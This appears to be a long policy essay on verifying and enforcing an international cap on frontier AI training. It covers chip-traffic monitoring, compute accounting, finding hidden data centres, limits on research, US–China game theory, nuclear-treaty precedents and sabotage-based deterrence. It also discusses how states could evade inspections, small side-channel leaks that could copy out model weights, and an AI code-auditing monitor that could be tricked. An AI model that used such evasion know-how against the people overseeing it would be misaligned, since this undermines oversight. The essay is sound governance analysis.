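Traffic between chips is one way to distinguish training a model from running it. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange corrections, while copies of a finished model can answer different questions without exchanging much data. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. A group could run a large model but could not usefully join with others to train one. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. Chips might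 still leak a little data by hidden routes, but MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that inspectors can tolerate small leaks. A leak of 5 kilobits per second would be useless for ordinary large-scale training, and copying out a model with 70 billion weights at that rate would take more than three years.

However, each group has to be too small to reach the cap on its own. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 128 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about three months, so inspectors enforcing that limit would need smaller groups or some way to check what happens inside each one. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because in both cases the model spends much of its time generating answers.

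Compute accounting is another approach. The owner declares every job, inspectors rerun parts of some jobs to see whether they get the same result, and any capacity left over is suspicious:

unexplained compute = (number of chips × speed × time) − verified compute.

The accounts would have to be extremely accurate. A site with 100,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in practice, performs about 10^26 FLOP in a month, so an error of 1 percent could hide a run of 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors would also need somewhere to rerun the jobs, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that rival governments could easily build a computing centre that both sides trusted not to leak their secrets.

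*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups the possible verification methods into six layers. Each layer, if fully developed, could detect violations on its own, so a violator would have to evade all six.

| Layer | How it works | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps signed records of its work | Limited versions exist | Owners or manufacturers may tamper with them |
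| Network taps | Devices copy the traffic between chips and compare it with the declared jobs | Proposed | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and other instruments check that the declared jobs explain the chips' activity | Proposed | The analysis needs computers both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Usable now | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
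| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Usable now | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | In use now | Other countries may be unable to confirm the findings |

The first three layers could give the most precise evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined cheat could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Security features in the chips are the most developed. Britain's AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot that tested a model while keeping each side's information secret from the other. But these features have a poor record against attackers. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant technology in 2024. Manufacturers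 usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, so a serious one could mean replacing millions of chips.

Add-on devices may therefore arrive sooner. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one such device, a secure processor attached to an existing AI chip, in less than two years. Most of the methods they examine need years of research, but they argue that access can often substitute for technology. An unfinished sensor matters less if a government lets inspectors examine the machines in person and read the code.

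As a last resort, MIRI's draft also calls for switching off any chips whose work inspectors cannot identify. This is the best reason for confidence about known sites. Doing it often would be expensive, because a site that is switched off can't run permitted models either.

### Searching for hidden sites

Nobody could hide a data centre as large as today's biggest. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2, in Memphis, with the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, and an Amazon site in Indiana whose computers draw 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how its researchers follow construction in satellite images and estimate each site's computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends imagery as one independent check among several.

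Koopmanschap and Barten use the example of cooling to explain why smaller sites are harder to recognise. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres. It needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled equipment, which look out of place beside such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container that looks unremarkable from outside.

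A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below, though four is a tiny sample. Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company can see a steady demand of 10 megawatts, but smelters and cryptocurrency mines use as much or more. A site with 100 chips uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, and there are millions of those. Getting the power company's records also requires the country's permission, which satellite imaging does not.

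These methods produce a list of suspicious buildings, which someone then has to inspect. MIRI's draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections in a country each year unless the Council raises the number. One estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. Twenty inspections would cover many of the suspicious large sites in a country if intelligence agencies had already narrowed the list, but very few of the small ones.

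Detection would be harder if a government tried to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not then rule out a facility with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The million or so chips that nobody can trace set a rough upper limit on a single hidden cluster. One branch of Plan A's story includes a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, but the story is set in a future with many more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their figure of 10,000 rests on one analysis of public information. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

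People are the other way in. Somebody has to install the chips, maintain the cooling and write the code. If each of 200 people had an independent 1 percent chance per year of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 percent.

If each person working on a secret project independently had a 1 percent chance of informing, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least one member of a 20-person project would inform, and the chance would rise with the number of people. The 1 percent is an illustration, and a state that chose its staff for loyalty or threatened their families could make it much lower. Governments could raise the odds by offering informants money, or asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion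 since 2010.

### Checking limits on research

Inspectors would find it much harder to enforce limits on research, because developing a good idea may take very little hardware. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study by Barnett which found that around half of the innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. A small group could do that work with half the hardware that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

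Some ideas look good in small experiments but fail in large ones, so researchers who want to advance AI eventually need more chips. A group might discover a better training method in secret, but it would have to submit its code to use the method on a large monitored cluster. Inspectors could then check the code for unfamiliar methods. This check would not work if the group had a large hidden cluster of its own.

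Inspectors could also monitor researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to progress, and that attendance at the main AI conferences is about 70,000. Officials could interview thousands of people and keep track of where they work, but doing this for tens of thousands would be much more work. The draft would also have to cover people who design chips.

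Scher lists 28 measures that could help detect violations. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are probably the most useful for finding secret projects. Inspectors could also interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already allows at the sites its inspectors visit. Lie detectors are too unreliable to be used for more than deciding what else to ask.

Known AI companies would face closer supervision. Full-time auditors could work inside them, as federal inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and alert a person only when it found signs of banned research. That would protect trade secrets, but inspectors would need to be sure the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Improvements in training data would be especially hard to police because no mature method exists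 for proving which data went into a model.

A ban might work reasonably well even if some violations escaped notice, because most researchers obey the law and investors would avoid illegal work. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. The estimate also assumes that people do the research. An automated project would need only chips and a capable model, so interviews would reveal much less. Close monitoring of software raises fewer objections than close monitoring of people, but inspectors can only monitor software on chips they know about. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem for research limits too.

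### How large a violation inspectors could catch

Whether a hidden cluster matters depends on what its owner could train with it. Take the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored. Scher and colleagues' times of a week to 10^22 FLOP and two years to 10^24 assume a low-precision number format. The following figures are the author's own arithmetic, with the more cautious assumption of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40 percent of that in practice:

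16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

At that rate, the cluster takes about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Inspectors should plan for the faster rate, because a cheat would use whichever format worked best. At either rate, one small cluster is a poor way to break the main ban.

The table extends the slower calculation to larger clusters. The largest runs of 2025 probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. The last column draws on judgements by Koopmanschap and Barten and by Scher and colleagues.

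| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Would inspectors find a site that its owner was hiding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | The draft allows it |
| 100 | 10 months | 80 years | Probably not, unless someone talked |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years | Doubtful |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months | Perhaps |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | Probably |

With full access, inspectors could be highly confident of catching a large forbidden run at a declared site, because they could shut down anything they did not understand. They could be almost as confident of finding a secret site as big as those of today's leading companies. They would probably find a secret site with 100,000 chips, but could not count on finding one with fewer than 10,000. They would also have to find the largest sites during construction, since a site with 100,000 chips could exceed the cap within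 a day of being switched on.

MIRI's limit is therefore too low for inspectors to reliably enforce against a government determined to cheat, which could exceed it in a month with a thousand hidden chips. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors would have a much better chance of catching a violation of that ban, because 10,000 hidden H100s would take about eight years to reach the threshold, but it would allow training runs a thousand times larger than MIRI's limit does.

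The best argument for the lower limit is that it leaves a margin for undetected cheating. A secret run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would break the agreement without producing anything more advanced than the models of 2025, as long as methods had not improved much. Hidden chips would also wear out, typically within a few years, and their owner could not replace them if new chips were controlled. But algorithmic progress would let the hidden chips do more. If the compute needed for a given result fell to a third each year, 1,000 hidden chips could do after three years what takes 27,000 today.

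## Whether the great powers would agree and comply

Gaps in detection matter most if a government signs a cap reluctantly or never signs, because a government that wants to keep an agreement has no reason to hide a thousand chips. Supporters of a cap therefore need to answer whether the United States and China would both agree to it and have reason to comply, and whether anyone could make either country stop if it refused or cheated.

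### When racing pays

Suppose each of two governments can either halt frontier AI development or race. A government that races alone wins an advantage worth W, and its rival loses the same amount. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the average gain from the advantage is zero. But any race has a probability q of ending in a catastrophe in which each side loses D. The table gives one government's expected payoff, using invented values of 10 for W and 100 for D.

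| What happens | Formula | If q is 5% | If q is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races and the other halts | (1 − q)W − qD | 4.5 | −12 |
| Both race | −qD | −5 | −20 |
| It halts and the other races | −(1 − q)W − qD | −14.5 | −28 |

A government that puts the risk at 5 percent does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival halts, the government gets 4.5 by racing and 0 by halting. If the rival races, it gets −5 by racing and −14.5 by halting. The rival reasons the same way, so the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get −5 when they could have had 0 by halting.

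At 20 percent, the government no longer wants to race alone, because −12 is worse than 0. It would still rather race than be the only one to halt. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these numbers, each side will keep the agreement if it thinks the other is more than 40 percent likely to keep it too. Even imperfect inspections might give it that much confidence.

The game changes from one to the other when q passes W / (W + D), which is about 9 percent here. The problem could even disappear if countries cut more corners when both race than when only one does. If one country racing creates a 20 percent risk and two create more than 28 percent, each does better by halting even if its rival races on, so neither needs a treaty.

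Whether leaders prefer to stop depends as much on what they expect to gain by winning as on the risk of catastrophe. If losing the race would be as bad as the catastrophe, the risk at which they would prefer to stop rises from 9 percent to 50 percent. In September 2026 Trump posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", according to Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. His Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Leaders who believe this will accept a very high risk before they prefer to stop.

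The New Indian Express article *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a fuller model by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In this model, one country can be ahead of the other, so the two may want different things. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops racing if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its supply of chips does not make it stop.

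Both governments therefore have to be afraid, and each has to know that the other is. If Washington puts the risk at 5 percent, it will race regardless of what Beijing thinks, and Beijing's best response is to race too, even if Beijing puts the risk at 20 percent.

Real governments also deal with each other repeatedly, so each can respond to cheating by cheating later. That threat often keeps both sides compliant, which is a good reason to start with small limits, where a cheat gains little. The threat is a much weaker deterrent near superintelligence, because the winner might never have to deal with its rivals again.

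### The comparison with tax havens

Opponents of a long halt sometimes compare it to closing tax havens. Governments would collect more if none of them undercut the others' taxes on capital, but havens have survived repeated attempts to close them because a small country with a low rate attracts foreign money. Advanced AI could enrich a country far more than low taxes do, so opponents argue that governments have little hope of holding every country to a halt for decades without something close to a world government.

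The temptation is similar, but a tax haven needs little more than a law, while an AI haven needs many advanced chips that only a few companies can make. The United States already tries to police potential AI havens. In November 2026 it began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using data centres there, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A tax haven also runs no risk of destroying itself, so only the first column of numbers in the table applies to it.

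Governments have made some progress on taxes too. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent. If a haven taxes a company at less than that, other countries can collect the difference without the haven's consent, so the haven gains little from its low rate. A coalition that denied chips to countries outside a cap would work in much the same way.

Later events support the critics more. Trump rejected the tax deal when he returned to office in January 2025, and a year later the other countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. Countries acting together can put pressure on Bermuda, but they gave way to the United States. The tax-haven argument is therefore weakest when applied to small countries and strongest when applied to the two that lead in AI. It also gets stronger over time, because a haven needs fewer chips as methods improve.

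### What Washington and Beijing have said

The US government opposes international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later Trump told the General Assembly that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. He also said in the speech, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

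Trump's position on dealing directly with China is less clear. In November 2026 he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". That week he also told Fox News that he and Xi Jinping both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together, CNA reported.

China is much friendlier to global institutions, but it has not proposed a cap. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, to help countries share technology and agree on common rules. Xi said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI. A body that spreads the technology would suit China, which is under American export controls, but a cap would stop it while it was still behind, unless the Americans stopped too.

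China's government also dislikes the inspections that a cap would require. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept giving outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. It concludes that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal to slow down as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

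The two governments have nevertheless started talking again. They held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks lapsed after the US administration changed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a new dialogue, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that in July the nuclear agreement was still the two governments' only concrete understanding on AI.

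In September, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In November, Bessent said, they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported his view that this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy. Both sides also expect to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

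Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, argues in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that countries can keep weapons under human control and set up crisis channels without trusting each other. An army whose own systems might start a war is safer if it controls them, whatever its enemy does. A pause is different because each side gives something up and must trust the other to do the same. The United States and China have so far agreed on the two measures that Amir considers easy, which may not show that they would agree to a cap.

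People close to the talks don't expect much more soon. One speaker in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) says the talks rest on mutual interest rather than trust. A Tsinghua University scholar quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow subjects such as testing methods and joint exercises. Guo Shan, an economist, told CNA that safety talks have probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China.

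### What the UN and the companies have asked for

The UN has created forums for discussing AI, but none that could limit it. In 2025, Secretary-General António Guterres launched a Global Dialogue open to every country and a scientific panel of 40 experts. He called the panel an early warning system in remarks the UN published as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*. In September 2026, the panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

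On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to go further and begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that he wants it in place by 2027, with independent oversight. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), governments would use comparable tests and common terms and learn from one another's serious incidents, but he did not want to assume that one set of rules suits everyone. His proposal covers information and common standards and does not include a cap on AI. He leaves office at the end of December.

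France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, TNW reported. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign at the launch. By the time of the Barbados summit, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

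The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the summit that companies should have to agree to the Paris principles to gain access to markets. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, had made a similar but stricter proposal in September, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). He called on every country to license AI developers, halt work on AI that improves itself and shut its markets to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Europe could close its market without permission from Washington or Beijing, so restricting market access is one of the few forms of pressure available to governments other than those two. But a company that lost its European customers could keep training models for the rest of the world, and the US government might respond with tariffs.

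The leading American companies have moved further than their government. In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier laboratory, with the same access as employees.
2. Laboratories in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with China, at four levels that run from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

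The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express. Sam Altman said OpenAI most clearly needed official support with international coordination, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*.

Amodei would combine the offer to China with tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against the copying of American models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A bigger lead would make it easier for the United States to slow down alone, but the measures would be an awkward way to open negotiations, because Beijing would see its rival trying to pull further ahead while asking for restraint.

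In November, Amodei asked for a law under which public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Altman and Greg Brockman published their proposal hours later, on 30 November. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and to raise the limits as safety methods improve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, which compares the two plans, notes that OpenAI's doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

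Altman and Brockman also describe an assurance problem inside the industry. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, without knowing whether other laboratories were applying similar standards. They say this put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic delayed its next model's training by at least six weeks. These pauses show that companies will sometimes accept a disadvantage without being forced to. But they were short, and both companies want AI to keep advancing. Neither is asking for the kind of cap that MIRI wants.

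### From sanctions to strikes

If a great power refused to join a cap, or joined and then cheated, other countries could put increasing pressure on it. They could start with sanctions, such as cutting off chips, chipmaking machines, money or customers. Next, they could turn to sabotage, such as corrupting a training run with a cyberattack or damaging a data centre's cooling. As a last resort, they could bomb data centres and the power stations that supply them. Each step would do more to stop the violator but bring a greater danger of war.

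An international authority would add little force of its own. It would have to rely mainly on American sanctions and weapons against China, and mainly on Chinese ones against the United States. A ruling might help persuade other countries to join in, but the country that acted would face much the same danger with or without it.

The United States and China have already tried sanctions on each other. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. Because each side was under pressure from the other, they then suspended the measures as part of a truce.

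Chip controls have slowed China without stopping it. Amir notes that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei within a year after controls were tightened to prevent this. But Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese chipmakers were still probably many years behind. Sanctions delay a determined country, but they also give it a reason to build its own supply, and once it has done so, the same sanctions are less effective.

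Sabotaging or bombing a nuclear power's AI programme would risk nuclear retaliation. Not every attack on a nuclear power provokes it. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged Russian strategic bombers at bases deep inside Russia, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But Ukraine was already at war for its survival, and the raid did not make Russia give up its aims. To enforce a cap, an attacker would have to keep hitting a nuclear power until it abandoned a programme it considered vital, and no responsible government could be confident of how much the other side would tolerate.

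### What nuclear enforcement achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, accepted each other's inspectors for decades. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year of the other's nuclear bases. They carried out 328, and by 2018 both had met the limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, and suspended the treaty a year later. The United States stopped sharing some of its own data in response, but it could not force Russia to readmit inspectors.

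So the treaty worked for as long as both sides wanted it, and nobody could enforce it afterwards. Cheating would also have gained very little, since fifty hidden warheads hardly matter to a country that already faces 1,550. An AI cap might lack this advantage, because a hidden project might matter enormously if it reached superintelligence first.

Rivals have also tended to limit only what they could see each other doing. The New Indian Express points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not. The SALT agreements of the 1970s capped missiles, which satellites could count. At the third of his four levels, Amodei wants a similar limit on how fast AI improves itself, but satellites cannot measure that.

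Countries without nuclear weapons have faced much harsher treatment, with mixed results. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Iraq then started a larger programme in secret. That programme ended only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council sent inspectors with exceptional powers. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly because it believed the programme had restarted. Investigators later found that it had ended in 1991, so the earlier enforcement had worked. An AI treaty that allowed strikes on uncertain evidence could lead to the same mistake.

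Iran kept to the nuclear limits of its 2015 agreement, as inspectors repeatedly confirmed, until after the United States left in 2018. By June 2025 it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month. The dispute continued after the bombing. By September 2026 a war in Iran had lasted nearly seven months, and Trump told the UN that he had to decide whether to make a deal or "annihilate the Islamic Republic", according to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully* (2026).

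North Korea shows how little protection against attack a country may need. In 1994 the United States considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery within range of Seoul made that extremely dangerous, even though North Korea had not yet tested a bomb. The two sides made a deal instead, and North Korea stopped producing plutonium for eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Russia and China then voted for several rounds of UN sanctions, but the sanctions did not reverse the programme, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored them.

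Outsiders have delayed or ended nuclear programmes in countries that could not hit back hard, though sometimes this meant going to war. They have never forced a country with working nuclear weapons to give them up. This record supports MIRI's hope that the United States and China together could hold smaller countries to a cap. Rivals can agree about third countries. The Korea Times reported that Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 that Iran must never have a nuclear weapon. But the record gives no reason to think that the United States or China could hold the other to a cap by force.

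### Deterrence without an authority

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that threats of sabotage could restrain the great powers without a treaty. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

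Their argument starts from the fears of a country that is behind in AI. If its rival builds superintelligence and controls it, the rival may dominate the world, and if the rival loses control, everyone may die. The country that is behind would accept neither risk, so it would try to stop the project first. It has ways to do so, because a frontier data centre is large, fragile and hard to hide. Spies could degrade a training run, hackers could attack the power supply and, as a last resort, missiles could destroy the building. Each government knows this, so none makes an open bid for superintelligence.

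Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that the great powers are already in this position. They want governments to make it more stable by spelling out how they would respond to particular provocations, building data centres far from cities and sharing enough information to prevent attacks by mistake.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is loose, as analysts at RAND pointed out soon after it appeared. In the Cold War each side threatened to retaliate for an unmistakable attack, whereas here a government has to strike first, on a guess about what its rival's computers are about to produce. From outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions. AI also advances in many small steps, and a government that has tolerated its rival's earlier steps will find it hard to justify a war over the next one. Finally, a strike destroys chips and buildings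 but leaves the methods, and perhaps copies of the weights.

Fear of sabotage could also make a crisis worse, since a country that expects an attack may bury its data centres, speed up its AI work or strike first. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that uncertainty about who is ahead could lead either power to consider pre-emptive attacks on data centres. It adds that Beijing might move against Taiwan, whose factories make American companies' chips, if it believed those companies were close to human-level AI.

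Supporters can fairly answer that deterrence does not require certainty. A government that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres might hesitate even at a modest risk of losing them. Inspections and deterrence could also support each other, because better information would reduce the danger of mistakes. Plan A combines them by backing a negotiated deal with a threat to each side's computing capacity, and MIRI's Protective Actions do something similar with written rules. Deterrence looks much weaker as a substitute for an agreement. By December 2026 AI models were helping to design their successors, and no government had publicly admitted sabotaging a rival's training run. Governments may not yet see enough danger to act, or they may be acting in secret, but there is no public sign that the threat has slowed anyone down.

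### Whether frightened leaders would enforce a cap

In the R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Adam Thierer, a longstanding critic of technology regulation, calls a worldwide regulatory authority "both unwise and unlikely to work". He argues that it would probably fail because no major power will promise not to develop its AI while its adversaries advance theirs, openly or in secret. He also thinks it unwise because an attempt to remove one existential risk can create others, including war.

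Thierer would rely on constant communication among governments, developers and professional bodies, and on informal norms. He accepts that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses of AI. He would also have the United States match every capability its adversaries have.

His prediction about the great powers fits what they have said and done since. His warning about war is a strong objection to any design that relies on air strikes against a nuclear power, but a much weaker one to a treaty whose only penalty is lost trade. His own remedy also has a weakness. If each country matches what its rivals build, the race continues, and norms do little for anyone who thinks the race itself is the danger.

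The best reply to Thierer is that he treats leaders' beliefs as fixed. Racing is the better choice for the governments he describes, which see AI mainly as a source of power. But leaders who thought superintelligence would probably kill them and their families would not need an authority to make them stop. They would police their own companies, open their data centres to inspection in return for the same from their rivals, and put heavy pressure on any smaller country that held out.

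Fear has changed policy quickly before. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and within ten months they had set up a hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. But they went on testing underground and kept building weapons. Fear can also speed up an arms race. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. Leaders who are afraid of AI may likewise race to develop it if they are more afraid of a rival's AI.

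Today's leaders are not frightened enough for the reply to apply. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" within days of Amodei's essay. That could change, and Chatham House thinks that lasting rules may come only in response to a crisis, once doing nothing would hurt politicians more than cooperating. To lead to a cap on training, the crisis would have to frighten both governments and happen before anyone had trained a model that could do irreversible harm. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was a mild event of this kind. Speeches, voluntary promises and an incident channel followed, but no government agreed to stop anything.

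## The argument that a global authority could become a permanent tyranny

Critics also fear that if a crisis frightened governments into creating an authority that could stop anyone from building dangerous AI, people might take control of it, use it for their own ends, and become impossible to remove.

### Tyranny, totalitarianism and lock-in

A tyranny is a government whose rulers use their power for themselves and answer to nobody. Most tyrannies are authoritarian, meaning they suppress political opposition but leave people's work, beliefs and family life largely alone. A totalitarian government tries to control those too. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan describes its aim as turning ordinary selfish people into willing servants of their rulers. People resist this, so totalitarian governments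 use terror on a huge scale. The governments of the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China killed more than 100 million civilians, and Caplan thinks they needed only a small part of that brutality to stay in power.

Authoritarian lock-in is bad government from which no recovery is possible. Elections, coups, revolts, foreign armies and the deaths of dictators have ended many terrible regimes. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people, but Vietnam drove it from power in 1979, after less than four years. A regime that killed far fewer people would still count as lock-in if nobody could ever hold it to account, remove it or outcompete it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* covers the extreme form of lock-in. The philosopher Toby Ord calls such a future an enforced "unrecoverable dystopia" and classes it with extinction, because either would permanently destroy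 humanity's prospects.

A permanent cap on AI would not by itself be a tyranny, because countries could live under one and still have free elections, just as many now do while banning human cloning. The economist Robin Hanson (2026), in *This Time Is Always Different*, expects a cap to last, because committees with the power to hold back a change until it looks good have typically blocked it indefinitely. But Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long halt is unlikely, because people would not forget a technology with such large benefits.

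### The argument in steps

The argument for lock-in has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An effective cap needs an authority that can coerce every state.
2. People tend to abuse power of that kind, or to seize it.
3. A global authority has no outside rival that could defeat it, outperform it or shelter its exiles.
4. Technology can remove the internal causes that have brought tyrannies down.
5. So an abusive global authority could last indefinitely.

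The argument needs all four premises to be true, so doubts about each one add up. If each had an even chance of being true, given that the ones before it were true, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen, or about 6 percent. That would still be alarming for an outcome that may be as bad as extinction, and supporters of a cap can hardly dismiss small chances of catastrophe when they rely on similar reasoning about AI. But the chance depends on which authority governments create.

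### What ended totalitarian states

In George Orwell's novel *1984*, a ruling group loses power only when an outside enemy conquers it, its misrule drives the masses to revolt, a discontented middle group becomes strong, or the rulers lose the will to govern. Caplan thinks conquest and loss of will explain most of how totalitarian regimes lost power in the twentieth century. The Nazis lost power only through military defeat. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while millions starved. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good.

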